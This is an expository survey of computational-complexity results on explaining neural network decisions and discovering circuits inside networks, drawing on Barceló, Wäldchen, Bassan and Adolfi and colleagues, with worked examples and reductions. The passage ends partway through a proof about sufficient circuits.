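# The practical value of computational-complexity results about explaining neural networks

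## What does it mean for an explanation to be hard to compute?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by doing arithmetic with a large set of numbers fixed during training. Anyone with access to the network can inspect those numbers, but inspecting them does not reveal why a particular image received a particular label. Interpretability researchers try to find out why. Some look for the parts of the input that determined a decision, and others look for the parts of the network that produced it. Computational complexity theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Since about 2020, theorists have applied it to interpretability and proved that many ways of explaining a network are intractable, meaning that under standard conjectures no efficient algorithm gives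 the right answer for every network.

Researchers disagree about how useful these proofs are. Critics object that the formal problems are not the ones interpretability researchers care about, and that worst-case hardness reveals little about the networks people train. Theorists answer that the results show which goals to give up, explain known failures of existing methods, and supply definitions and algorithms for later empirical work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), one of the papers that cite the complexity results, presents a method with provable guarantees for finding circuits inside networks. Much of the disagreement is about what a hardness theorem implies, which depends on a few definitions.

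### Explanation queries

An explanation query is a precise question about a model whose answer counts as an explanation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) motivates several such queries with the example of a journal that lets a machine-learning system reject papers. A rejected author might want to know the smallest revision that would have got the paper accepted. Or the editor might reply that the system rejects any paper over ten pages in a font below 11 points, whatever its other features.

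A smaller model makes the definitions easier to check. It takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value most of them have. On the input (1,1,0) it outputs 1.

A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the model's decision whatever values the other features take. Here the first two inputs are a sufficient reason, because while both are 1, the third cannot change the majority. The first input alone is not, because (1,0,0) gives 0. The full set of features is always a sufficient reason, so the interesting query asks for a small one. A cardinally minimal sufficient reason has the fewest features of any, while a subset-minimal one stops being sufficient if any of its features is removed. For example, if a model outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1 or the second and third are both 1, then on (1,1,1) the second and third inputs together are subset-minimal but not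 cardinally minimal, because the first input alone is also sufficient.

A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input, usually the smallest, that changes the decision. Flipping the first input of (1,1,0) changes the output from 1 to 0, so one change is enough. Counting completions is a more statistical query. A completion is one way to fill in the remaining features after some are fixed, and the query counts how many completions make the model output 1. With the first input fixed at 1, three of the four completions do. With the third fixed at 0, only one of the four does.

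All of these treat the model as a box with inputs and an output. A circuit is a subset of the network's internal components (neurons, filters, attention heads) proposed as responsible for a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) formalized a family of queries about circuits. Suppose the majority model has three hidden neurons, one for each pair of inputs. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 when both inputs in its pair are 1, and the output neuron gives 1 when at least one hidden neuron does. On (1,1,0), only the neuron for the first and second inputs is active. Deleting the other two doesn't change the output, so the remaining circuit is faithful on this input, meaning that it reproduces the full network's behaviour. Faithfulness is local if it holds for one input or a finite set of known inputs, and global if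 it holds for every possible input. This circuit is not globally faithful, because on (1,0,1) it outputs 0 where the network outputs 1. Global faithfulness here requires all three hidden neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues also define a weaker target, the quasi-minimal circuit, which is valid and contains at least one known element whose removal makes it invalid. An example is a circuit that keeps both the neuron for inputs one and two and the neuron for inputs one and three. On (1,1,0), this circuit is faithful and removing the first neuron would break it, but the second neuron does nothing.

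### The cost of trying everything

The obvious way to find the smallest sufficient reason is to go through every subset of features, hold those features fixed, and run the model on every completion of the rest. Fixing *k* of *n* features leaves 2^(n−k) completions. Over all subsets, this takes 3^n checks, because in each check every feature is either held fixed, freed and set to 0, or freed and set to 1. For the majority model, the total is 8 + 12 + 6 + 1 = 27. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, *n* is 784 and the total is about 10^374. Storing each output would avoid repeated runs, but there are still 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236.

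A problem can be easy even if brute force is slow, because a shortcut may exist. The majority model has a shortcut because a single neuron can compute the same function by adding its three inputs and checking whether the sum reaches 2. For single neurons, Barceló and colleagues give a fast method that ranks the features by how strongly each one pushes towards the decision, then tests the top *k*. On (1,1,0), the top feature alone fails and the top two succeed, with no search through subsets. The question for complexity theory is whether any shortcut works for networks in general.

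"Quick" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the instance's size. That size is the length of the description given to the algorithm, which for a network is roughly its weights and biases. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, a study of which inputs a fixed system can do without, Simas (2026) contrasts a compact description of a system with a full table of its responses, which has 2^n rows for *n* binary inputs. Scanning the table takes time proportional to its length, which is quick if the table is the input, but not if the input is a network whose description is far shorter than the table.

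### Five classes of problem

Complexity theorists usually restate a search as a yes-or-no question with a numerical limit, such as "is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features?" If this question is hard, so is the search, because anyone who could find the smallest sufficient reason could answer the question by comparing its size with *k*. Theorists then sort the questions into classes by their logical form.

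P contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. One example is whether a circuit gives the same output as the network on a particular input. An algorithm can check this by running both and comparing their outputs.

NP contains questions of the form "is there an *x* that passes this quick test?" One example is the counterfactual query, "is there a change to at most *k* features that flips the decision?" Finding such a change may take a long search, but anyone can check a proposed change by running the network. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares such problems to a jigsaw puzzle, which can take hours to assemble but only a glance to verify.

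The counterpart of NP is coNP, whose questions have the form "do all *x* pass?" Checking a proposed sufficient reason is such a question, since every completion must leave the decision unchanged. One counterexample refutes the proposal, as (1,0,0) did for the first input alone, but no one knows a general way to produce an equally short proof of a "yes". A table in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists whether some input can reach a given output as complete for NP (among the hardest problems in it), and several properties that must hold for all inputs as complete for coNP.

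The question of whether a small sufficient reason exists combines the two forms: is there a set of at most *k* features such that every completion preserves the decision? Questions of this form make up Sigma-2-p, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains the hierarchy as a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier. Here, Verifier picks the features to hold fixed, and Falsifier fills in the others to try to change the decision. For the input (1,1,0) with *k* = 2, Verifier holds the first two features fixed and wins. With *k* = 1, Falsifier can always change the decision by setting the free features to 0. These questions look harder than NP because even a correct guess is difficult to check, since the check is itself a coNP problem.

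Finally, #P (read "sharp P") contains problems that involve counting how many inputs pass a test, whereas NP problems involve only deciding whether any input does. Counting completions is the explanation query of this kind.

Theorists believe that NP is strictly harder than P, that Sigma-2-p is strictly harder than NP, and that #P is harder than all three, but nobody has proved any of these claims.

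### Reductions, and what "hard" claims

Nobody has yet proved that any NP problem lacks a fast algorithm, so theorists compare problems with one another using reductions. A reduction is a fast way to translate every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. The usual starting point is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed in the early 1970s that every problem in NP reduces to SAT.

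SAT in turn reduces to the counterfactual query. Given a formula with *n* variables, we can build a network that computes it from NOT and AND gates, which are enough to express any formula. A neuron with weight −1 and bias 1 computes NOT, and a neuron with *m* inputs, all weights 1 and bias −(*m*−1) computes AND. The network is not much larger than the formula. We run it on the input of all zeros. If the output is 1, that assignment satisfies the formula. If the output is 0, we use the counterfactual query to check whether changing at most *n* features flips the decision. Since the network has only *n* features, the answer is yes exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A fast algorithm for the counterfactual query would therefore solve SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

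The translation, or reduction, runs from a problem already known to be hard to the new one, which shows that the new problem is at least as hard. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete.

"No polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP" is a conditional claim. Either no algorithm for the query is both fast and always right, or every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, including many for which people have searched for decades without finding one. Most theorists think the second possibility is very unlikely.

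The requirement that an algorithm always be right matters as much as the requirement that it be fast. Complexity theorists rate an algorithm by its slowest run over all instances of a given size, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they assign complexity to problems, which are infinite sets of instances. An instance of an explanation query includes the network, so the worst case covers every possible network, including artificial ones that encode a logic puzzle, like the network in the reduction above. Worst-case hardness therefore leaves open how hard the typical instance is.

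Adolfi and colleagues defend this worst-case standard because little is known about the space of interpretability problems, so it makes sense to ask first which of them can be solved without additional assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* similarly say of the whole field that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure unless one can be fairly specific about which inputs are likely. Barceló and colleagues list the worst-case focus among the limitations of their own framework.

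### Small parameters and approximate answers

A problem that is hard in general may still be easy when a particular quantity is small. Parameterized complexity studies when this happens. In the Vertex Cover problem, for example, the task is to find *k* nodes that together touch every edge of a graph. At least one end of each edge must be in the cover, so an algorithm can pick an uncovered edge, try adding each end in turn, and repeat until it has chosen *k* nodes. The running time is about 2^k times the size of the graph. With *k* = 10, the exponential factor is 1,024 however large the graph is. Vertex Cover is therefore fixed-parameter tractable, which means it can be solved efficiently as long as *k* is small.

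Clique is the problem of finding *k* nodes that are all connected to one another. It is also NP-complete, but nobody knows how to make the exponential part of the running time depend only on *k*. Trying every group of ten among a thousand nodes means checking about 2.6 × 10^23 groups. Clique is W[1]-hard. W[1]-hardness plays the same role for parameterized problems as NP-hardness does for ordinary ones, and it rests on a similar unproved conjecture. For explanation queries, the candidate parameters include the depth of the network, the size of the requested circuit and the number of suspected neurons.

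Another way to handle a hard problem is to accept an answer close to the best one. For Vertex Cover, a simple, fast algorithm always returns a cover at most twice the smallest size. A similar guarantee for sufficient reasons would mean that if ten pixels suffice, the algorithm returns at most twenty. Other guarantees allow a fixed number of extra elements or an occasional error. A problem is inapproximable with respect to a particular guarantee when even an answer that meets that guarantee is hard to compute.

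Whether it is hard to count the completions on which a model outputs 1 depends on the kind of accuracy required. A random sample of about 18,500 completions is enough to estimate the share with output 1 to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, for any number of features (this follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error). But the sample cannot distinguish a count of zero from a count of one, so it does not guarantee an estimate within, say, 10% of the true count. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no fast randomized algorithm gives that guarantee for neural networks.

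### What a hardness theorem leaves open

A hardness theorem describes how running time grows with the size of the input, and does not give a running time for any particular network. Even in principle, whether that growth is polynomial is only a rough guide to what is practical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an algorithm taking n^1000 steps counts as feasible and one taking 2^(0.000001n) steps does not, although the second takes only two steps on an input of size one million. SAT, the standard example of a hard problem, is often easy to solve for the instances that arise in practice.

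Structure in a particular model can also make an exact answer feasible to compute. Simas proves that checking whether a system can do without one of its inputs is coNP-complete when the system is given as a compact description. The same paper answers that kind of question exactly for a classifier of handwritten digits, which reads sixteen image blocks with four possible values each. There are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, but because the classifier is a decision tree, comparing its leaves covers them all. Eleven blocks are enough to recover its predictions on 510 held-out images, but fifteen are needed to recover them on all possible inputs.

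A theorem of this kind also does not rule out heuristics, which are methods that often work but come with no guarantee. If a problem is NP-hard, then unless P = NP, the number of instances on which a fast heuristic fails must grow faster than any polynomial in their size. But the total number of instances grows exponentially, so a heuristic can fail that often and still be right on nearly all of them.

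## What has been proved about explaining a decision by its inputs?

People who work with machine learning often say that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks, without defining "more interpretable". Barceló and colleagues proposed a definition that makes such claims provable. One class of models is more interpretable than another, for a given explanation query, if the query falls into an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. For example, if finding the smallest counterfactual takes polynomial time for trees and is NP-hard for networks, then trees are more interpretable for that query, assuming P ≠ NP. They do not present this as the definitive notion of interpretability, and the paper's reviewers also had doubts about it.

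The comparison covers three classes of model, all with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. A perceptron is a single neuron. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. A multi-layer perceptron is a neural network with one or more hidden layers of neurons before the output. Each hidden neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A free binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time, never tests the same feature twice on one path, and ends in a yes or a no. A decision tree is a flowchart of this kind whose paths never rejoin after splitting.

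The table gives the results of Barceló and colleagues for four queries.

| Query | Free binary decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multi-layer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a counterfactual with at most *k* changes? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features? | NP-complete | P | Sigma-2-p-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
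| How many completions give output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are the hardest class in every row, tied with perceptrons on counting. According to the paper, most of the proofs are routine or follow from known techniques. The exceptions are the proofs of the two hardness results for the smallest sufficient reason.

### Trees against linear models

Whether trees or linear models such as perceptrons are more interpretable depends on the query. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons, but counting completions is easier for trees.

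Each feature of a perceptron contributes to the total separately, so setting each free feature to whichever value lowers the total gives the worst completion. Suppose the weights are 3, −5 and −2, the bias is 0 and the input is (1,0,1). The total is 1, so the output is 1. Fixing the second feature at 0 helps most, because it prevents the −5 from being added. It is not enough alone, since setting the first feature to 0 would bring the total to −2. Fixing the first feature at 1 as well guarantees a total of at least 1. The fast method for single neurons therefore only has to test the top-ranked features.

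The effect of one feature in a decision tree can depend on the values of others, and Barceló and colleagues use this to encode a hard graph problem called dominating set. The task is to choose at most *k* nodes in a graph of one-way links with no loops, so that every other node has a link from a chosen one. The tree has one feature per node and tests each node's feature before those of any nodes that link to it. It continues until it finds a 0, then tests the nodes that link to that node and outputs 1 if any of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. On the input of all ones, a set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when the corresponding nodes dominate the graph. So a person may be able to follow every path in a tree and still have no fast way to find the shortest reason for one of its decisions.

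Counting, by contrast, is easier for decision trees than for perceptrons. Every input follows exactly one path through a tree, so a leaf reached after *d* questions accounts for 2^(n−d) of the 2^n inputs, and adding up these numbers for the leaves labelled 1 gives the answer. Counting for a perceptron includes the knapsack problem of counting how many subsets of a set of items weigh at most a given limit, which is #P-complete. However, the exact count for a perceptron takes polynomial time if the weights are small whole numbers, and a fast algorithm can approximate it to within any chosen percentage for any weights. Under standard assumptions, neither is true for networks.

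These classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness results already hold for a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore use parameterized complexity, with the number of changes in a counterfactual as the small parameter. They show that networks with 3*t* + 3 layers are more interpretable in this sense than networks with 9*t* + 27 layers for every integer *t* ≥ 1, so the smallest case compares 6 layers with 36. The theorem assumes that the weights have few digits relative to the network's size. It also assumes another unproved conjecture, that a certain hierarchy of parameterized classes does not collapse. The theorem does not separate 6 layers from 12, so it is weak evidence for the common belief that each extra layer makes a network harder to interpret.

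### From a logical formula to a network

Translating a formula into a network gate by gate is enough to prove the hardness results for networks. A more compact translation, which uses one neuron per clause, shows how shallow a network can be while its decisions are still hard to explain.

SAT stays NP-complete for formulas that are lists of three-part clauses. Each part, called a literal, is a variable or its negation, and the formula is true if every clause contains at least one true literal. Write a literal as *x* if the variable is plain and as 1 − *x* if it is negated. The value of a clause with literals l1, l2 and l3 is then

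1 − ReLU(1 − l1 − l2 − l3).

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU gives 1 and the clause is 0. If at least one literal is 1, the quantity inside the ReLU is 0 or less, so the ReLU gives 0 and the clause is 1. To check that all *m* clauses hold, another neuron computes

ReLU(sum of the clause values − (m − 1)).

This is 1 if all *m* clauses are 1. If any clause is 0, the sum is at most *m* − 1 and the result is 0.

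For the formula "(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3)", the neuron for the first clause computes ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3). The neuron for the second clause computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1), because 1 − x1 and 1 − x2 replace the negated literals. On the input (1,1,0), the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the first clause holds, the second fails and the network outputs 0. On (1,0,0), both neurons give 0, so both clauses hold and the network outputs 1.

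The reduction from SAT to the counterfactual query works with both this network and the gate-by-gate one. This network can also be used to prove that checking a sufficient reason is hard. If it outputs 0 on the all-zeros input, the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when the network outputs 0 on every input, meaning that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

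Barceló and colleagues prove the counterfactual result by reduction from Vertex Cover instead, and their proof shows that the problem is hard even when a counterfactual is certain to exist. Their formula has one variable for each node of a graph and a clause "u or v" for each edge. Setting every variable to 1 satisfies the formula, so the all-zeros input always has a counterfactual. But a counterfactual with at most *k* changes is a vertex cover with at most *k* nodes, and finding one is NP-hard.

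The compact translation also needs only one hidden layer. Each clause neuron is active only if its clause fails. The output neuron gives each clause neuron the weight −1 and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0, which means that no clause fails. One hidden layer is therefore enough to make the counterfactual query NP-hard and checking sufficient reasons coNP-hard. With no hidden layer, the model is a perceptron, and both queries can be answered in polynomial time.

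Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still, and the proof for networks starts from a problem that Umans had shown to be Sigma-2-p-complete. The input is a formula that is an OR of terms, each an AND of literals. The question is whether at most *k* literals of the last term guarantee that the formula is true, whatever values the other variables take. This is almost the sufficient-reason query for an input that satisfies the last term, except that a sufficient reason might also use variables from outside that term. To prevent this, Barceló and colleagues make *k* + 1 copies of the formula, each with its own copies of the outside variables, and require every copy of the formula to be true. A reason with at most *k* features leaves at least one copy of the formula with none of its outside variables fixed, so fixing outside variables doesn't help.

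Joining the copies takes extra layers, but another way of copying avoids this:

- Replace each outside variable *y* with *k* + 1 "yes" features and *k* + 1 "no" features, all equal to 1 in the input that needs explaining.
- Wherever a term needed *y* to be true, require all of its yes features to be 1. Wherever a term needed *y* to be false, require all of its no features to be 1.
- For each pair of one yes feature and one no feature of the same variable, add a term that is true when both are 0.

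A reason with at most *k* features cannot fix all the yes features or all the no features at 1. Falsifier, who fills in the free features, can therefore make *y* false by setting a yes feature to 0, or true by setting a no feature to 0. Doing both makes one of the added terms true, so it does not help Falsifier. The formula is still an OR of terms, which a network can compute with one hidden neuron per term and an output that is active when any of them is. So the smallest-sufficient-reason query is Sigma-2-p-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer, and limiting depth does not make it easier in the worst case.

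### Reasons that allow exceptions

A sufficient reason must guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, which is a very strict requirement for images. Altering a small region of a picture can often change a classifier's label, so a sufficient reason may have to cover much of the picture even when the object in it is small. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) therefore studied a more lenient query in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*. They call a set of features δ-relevant if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when the other features take random values. They argue that many practical methods already aim at this, because those methods test which features matter by randomizing the rest.

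Allowing exceptions does not make the exact problem easier. For every fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most *k* features exists is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains all of Sigma-2-p. The NP part comes from searching through possible sets, and the PP part comes from checking each one by deciding exactly whether its share of favourable completions reaches a threshold.

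The exact threshold is a somewhat artificial source of difficulty, since it rarely matters whether a probability is 0.9 or slightly less. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also consider a version with a gap γ, where an algorithm must accept sets that reach δ, must reject sets that fall below δ − γ, and may do either in between. The algorithm can then check a set by random sampling. With γ = 0.1, their bound shows that 220 random completions are enough to get the right verdict at least two times in three, and repeating the test makes errors rarer.

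Even with the gap, finding a small set remains hard. Returning all *d* features gives a set at most *d* times the smallest possible size. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any positive α, so no fast algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee than returning the whole input.

The proof builds a model from a SAT formula. The model outputs 1 if the formula is true or if *M* extra features are all 1, and the input to be explained is all ones. Each variable of the formula is replaced by an AND of several features, so fixing all of a variable's features makes it true, and leaving them random makes it almost certainly false. With 100 variables and δ = 0.9, ten features per variable are enough. If the formula is satisfiable, fixing the features of the variables that should be true gives a δ-relevant set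 of at most 1,000 features. If it is not satisfiable, every δ-relevant set must include nearly all of the *M* extra features, and *M* can be far larger than 1,000. Any algorithm that could distinguish a small minimum set size from a very large one would therefore solve SAT.

These results are for logical circuits, but they also apply to ReLU networks, which can represent circuits efficiently. Part of the difficulty remains even for decision trees. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest δ-relevant set for a tree, for any fixed δ above 0 and up to 1.

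They also studied subset-minimal reasons, which are easy to find for trees when no exceptions are allowed. A greedy algorithm starts with all the features and drops each one whose removal leaves the rest sufficient. This works because adding features to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. That no longer holds when exceptions are allowed, because adding features can lower the probability that the decision stays the same. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a picture of a cat and a dog, where a region showing the cat becomes less relevant to the label "cat" if it grows to include the dog.

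Arenas and colleagues construct a tree with three features on which the greedy algorithm fails. For the input (1,1,1), fixing all three features keeps the decision with probability 1, fixing any one or two keeps it with probability 1/2, and fixing none keeps it with probability 5/8. If the threshold δ is 5/8, the empty set is good enough, but the algorithm starts with all three features and stops because it cannot drop any one of them. When δ is part of the problem's input, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal reason for every tree unless P = NP. The paper leaves open whether this is also true for a fixed δ below 1, and it identifies some kinds of tree for which the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

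### Restricting the query to realistic inputs

Sufficient reasons and δ-relevant sets both take into account completions that would never occur in practice, such as a photograph with random noise around a few fixed pixels. One could instead require a reason to hold only for realistic inputs. This needs a way to tell which inputs are realistic, and using a neural network for that can make even a simple model hard to explain.

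Checking a sufficient reason takes polynomial time for a perceptron alone, but it is coNP-hard when a second network filters out unrealistic inputs. To see why, suppose the perceptron outputs the value of one feature, *z*, and the second network classes an input as realistic if *z* is 0 or if the other features satisfy a given formula. The perceptron outputs 0 on the input of all zeros. The empty set is a sufficient reason for that output among realistic inputs exactly when no realistic input has *z* = 1, which means that the formula is unsatisfiable.

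A filter may also hide the errors that an explanation should reveal. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a faulty boat classifier that actually recognizes water. If every realistic picture of a boat has water around it, then fixing the boat's pixels keeps the label "boat" in every realistic completion, and the boat appears to be the reason for the label. If the completions ignored the link between boats and water, only fixing the water's pixels would keep the label.

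### One decision or every decision

All of these queries are local, meaning they concern the model's decision on one input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compared them with global versions. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input, so the model's output never depends on any other feature.

Bassan and colleagues found that for decision trees and neural networks, explaining one decision is harder than explaining all of them, contrary to what one might expect. The task is to find the smallest set of inputs that is sufficient to determine the model's output. In decision trees, this is NP-complete for one decision but takes polynomial time for all decisions. In linear models, explaining all decisions is harder, as expected: the task takes polynomial time for one decision and is coNP-complete for all of them.

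A single decision can have a huge number of smallest sufficient reasons. If a model outputs the majority of 21 features and all of them are 1, any 11 of them are enough, which gives 352,716 equally small reasons. For all inputs at once, however, there is only one subset-minimal sufficient reason, which is the set of features that ever matter. A feature matters if changing it alone can change the output. An algorithm can therefore test the features one at a time instead of searching through combinations.

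The difficulty of the test depends on the model. In a tree, an algorithm can compare every pair of leaves with different labels. In a linear model, a feature with a small weight matters only if the other features can bring the total close enough to the threshold. Checking whether they can is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. For example, with weights 4, 4 and 1, the last feature matters if the total must reach 5, but not if it must reach 6. For a neural network, a list of *k* + 1 features that matter, with a pair of inputs for each, is a quickly checkable proof that no global reason of *k* features exists. This puts the global query in coNP, below the local query, which is Sigma-2-p-complete.

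An easier query does not necessarily give a more useful answer. In Simas's digit classifier, fifteen of the sixteen image blocks are needed to recover the predictions on all possible inputs. Knowing that nearly every block matters for some input explains very little about how the classifier works.

### What practitioners and regulators can ask for

Counterfactuals are the most natural explanation for someone who wants a different decision, and the smallest one is also hard to approximate. A simpler form of the escape-route construction shows this. Take a formula with *n* variables that is false when they are all 0, and build a network that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if *M* extra features are all 1. The network outputs 0 when every feature is 0. If the formula is satisfiable, changing at most *n* features flips this output. If not, flipping it requires changing all *M* extra features.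 An algorithm that always came within a factor smaller than *M*/*n* of the smallest counterfactual would tell the two cases apart, and so solve SAT. Since *M* can be any fixed power of *n*, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) here either, where *d* is the total number of features, unless P = NP.

Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that people who build explanation tools cannot give practical guarantees as long as networks can represent arbitrary logical functions. Their hard instances already fit into networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights, so excluding them by limiting size would defeat the purpose of using networks. Any useful restriction would have to come from the structure of the training data, which researchers do not yet understand well enough. Until they do, Wäldchen and colleagues recommend heuristics with thorough numerical testing. That advice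 is reasonable, although it rests on a worst-case theorem.

A regulator faces a similar limit. Suppose a rule required lenders to tell every rejected applicant the smallest change that would have got the loan approved. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee finding that change, or even one nearly as small, for arbitrary networks. But lenders could follow weaker rules. They could list the differences between a rejected applicant and any approved one. This is a valid counterfactual, which the lender can confirm with a single run of the model, although the list may be much longer than necessary. A rule could also ask only for changes to a few features. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 4,525 ways to change between one and three of them, and a lender could try them all. Or a rule could require trees or linear models for such decisions, since the smallest change is quick to find for both,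 though these models may be less accurate.

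## What has been proved about finding circuits inside a network?

Researchers who look inside a network can read every weight, record the activity of every neuron, and switch off any neuron to see what changes. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether this complete access makes networks easy to understand. They were writing for cognitive scientists. Because nobody can record or silence every neuron in a brain, some cognitive scientists hope to discover theories of language or vision by taking trained networks apart.

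They call this hope folklore, and they examined it by formalizing two queries. The first is to find the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output on a given input, and the second is to find the smallest circuit that does so on every possible input. Both are NP-hard. They conclude that insights inside a trained network, if there are any, might be no easier to find than insights about the world outside. That conclusion goes further than the theorems, which do not compare networks with brains. Silencing one neuron is quick in a network and may be impossible in a brain, and the hardness results don't change that. But the theorems do show that running each experiment quickly is not enough, because a researcher still has to find the right one among exponentially many.

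A year later, Adolfi and colleagues extended the analysis to a family of circuit queries. They chose the queries for what the answers would let a researcher describe, predict or control.

### What a researcher might ask about a circuit

The majority model from the first section is small enough to illustrate most of these queries. It has one hidden neuron for each pair of inputs. Each hidden neuron is active when both of its inputs are 1, and the model outputs 1 if any hidden neuron is active. Removing a neuron means setting its output to 0.

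A sufficient circuit reproduces the network's output when all other neurons are removed, so a researcher can predict the output by running the circuit alone. On the input (1,1,1), all three hidden neurons are active, and any one of them is enough to reproduce the output. The smallest sufficient circuit is the shortest description of how the network can produce that output.

A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit, not counting the input and output neurons, which every circuit contains. On (1,1,1), a necessary circuit must include all three hidden neurons, because each of them is sufficient without the others. Removing a necessary circuit always stops the behaviour, however many backups the network has. Adolfi and colleagues also describe necessary circuits informally as the neurons that all circuits for a behaviour share, but their formal definition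 requires only an overlap. The two descriptions differ in this example, where no hidden neuron belongs to every sufficient circuit.

The ablation query is to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the network's output. The clamping query is similar, but it fixes the chosen neurons at a value that need not be 0. A researcher who solved either query would know which neurons the network currently depends on and how to switch a behaviour off.

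A set can pass the ablation test without being a necessary circuit. One example is a network with five hidden neurons, given an input on which *a*, *b* and *c* each output 1. The other two neurons compute *d* = ReLU(2*a* + 2*b* − 2) and *e* = ReLU(3*c* − *a* − *b*), and the network outputs 1 if *d* + *e* is at least 3.

| Hidden neurons kept | *d* | *e* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 1 | 1 |
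| All except *a* | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All except *a* and *b* | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Only *c* and *e* | removed | 3 | 1 |

Removing *a* changes the output, but removing *b* as well restores the original output. So *a* alone is a valid answer to the ablation query, although the smallest sufficient circuit, which consists of *c* and *e*, does not contain it.

Setting a neuron to 0 is somewhat arbitrary, because the neuron may rarely take that value in normal use. Activation patching avoids this by copying the neuron's activity from another input. For example, the majority model outputs 1 on (1,1,0) and 0 on (0,0,1). If we run it on (0,0,1) but give the neuron for the first two inputs the activity it had on (1,1,0), the output changes to 1. The patching query is the problem of finding a small set of neurons whose activity on one input, when copied into runs on several others, gives them the same output as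 the first. These neurons would be natural places to steer the network.

The robustness query is whether the output stays the same after removing any *k* neurons from a given set. The majority model's output on (1,1,1) stays the same after removing any two of its hidden neurons, but its output on (1,1,0) changes if the only active hidden neuron is removed. The answer measures how much redundancy supports a behaviour.

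Finally, a researcher might look for neurons that respond to a concept. Given two sets of inputs, such as pictures with and without dogs, the task is to find neurons whose activity reaches a threshold on every input in the first set and on none in the second. Adolfi and colleagues call these gnostic neurons and suggest that a researcher could use them to edit how a network handles the concept.

### Which queries are hard

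The table gives the main results for multi-layer perceptrons, with separate columns for local queries (about known inputs) and global ones (about all possible inputs).

| Query | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most *k* neurons? | NP-complete | Sigma-2-p-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Is there a necessary circuit with at most *k* neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
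| Does removing or clamping some set of at most *k* neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does patching some set of at most *k* neurons transfer the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output stay the same after the removal of any *k* suspects? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to a concept? | P | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient or patched circuit | P | open |

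The table lists a query as only "NP-hard" where Adolfi and colleagues place it between NP and Sigma-2-p without settling its exact class. In the global ablation query, removing the set must change the output on every possible input. The weaker version, which requires a change on at least one input, is also NP-hard.

The global robustness query is coNP-complete, like the local version. It is in coNP because a set of removed neurons and one input on which the output changes are enough to prove that a network is not robust, and anyone can check this proof by running the network twice.

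The difference between local and global sufficient circuits matters in practice because it affects which tools are available. Since the local query is in NP, it can be translated quickly into a satisfiability problem, and satisfiability solvers work well on many practical instances. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these solvers, though they do not test any on a network. No such fast translation exists for the global query unless Sigma-2-p equals NP. Adolfi and colleagues also argue that this gap between the local and global queries helps explain why some circuits that pass tests on a dataset fail on other inputs.

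### Why small circuits are hard to find

The proof for sufficient circuits starts from Clique, the search for *k* mutually connected nodes. Given a graph, it builds a network with four layers:

- one input neuron
- one neuron per node of the graph, which copies the input
- one neuron per edge, which is active only if the neurons for both of its ends are active
- one output neuron, which gives 1 only if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 edge neurons are active, the number of edges among *k* nodes that are all connected.

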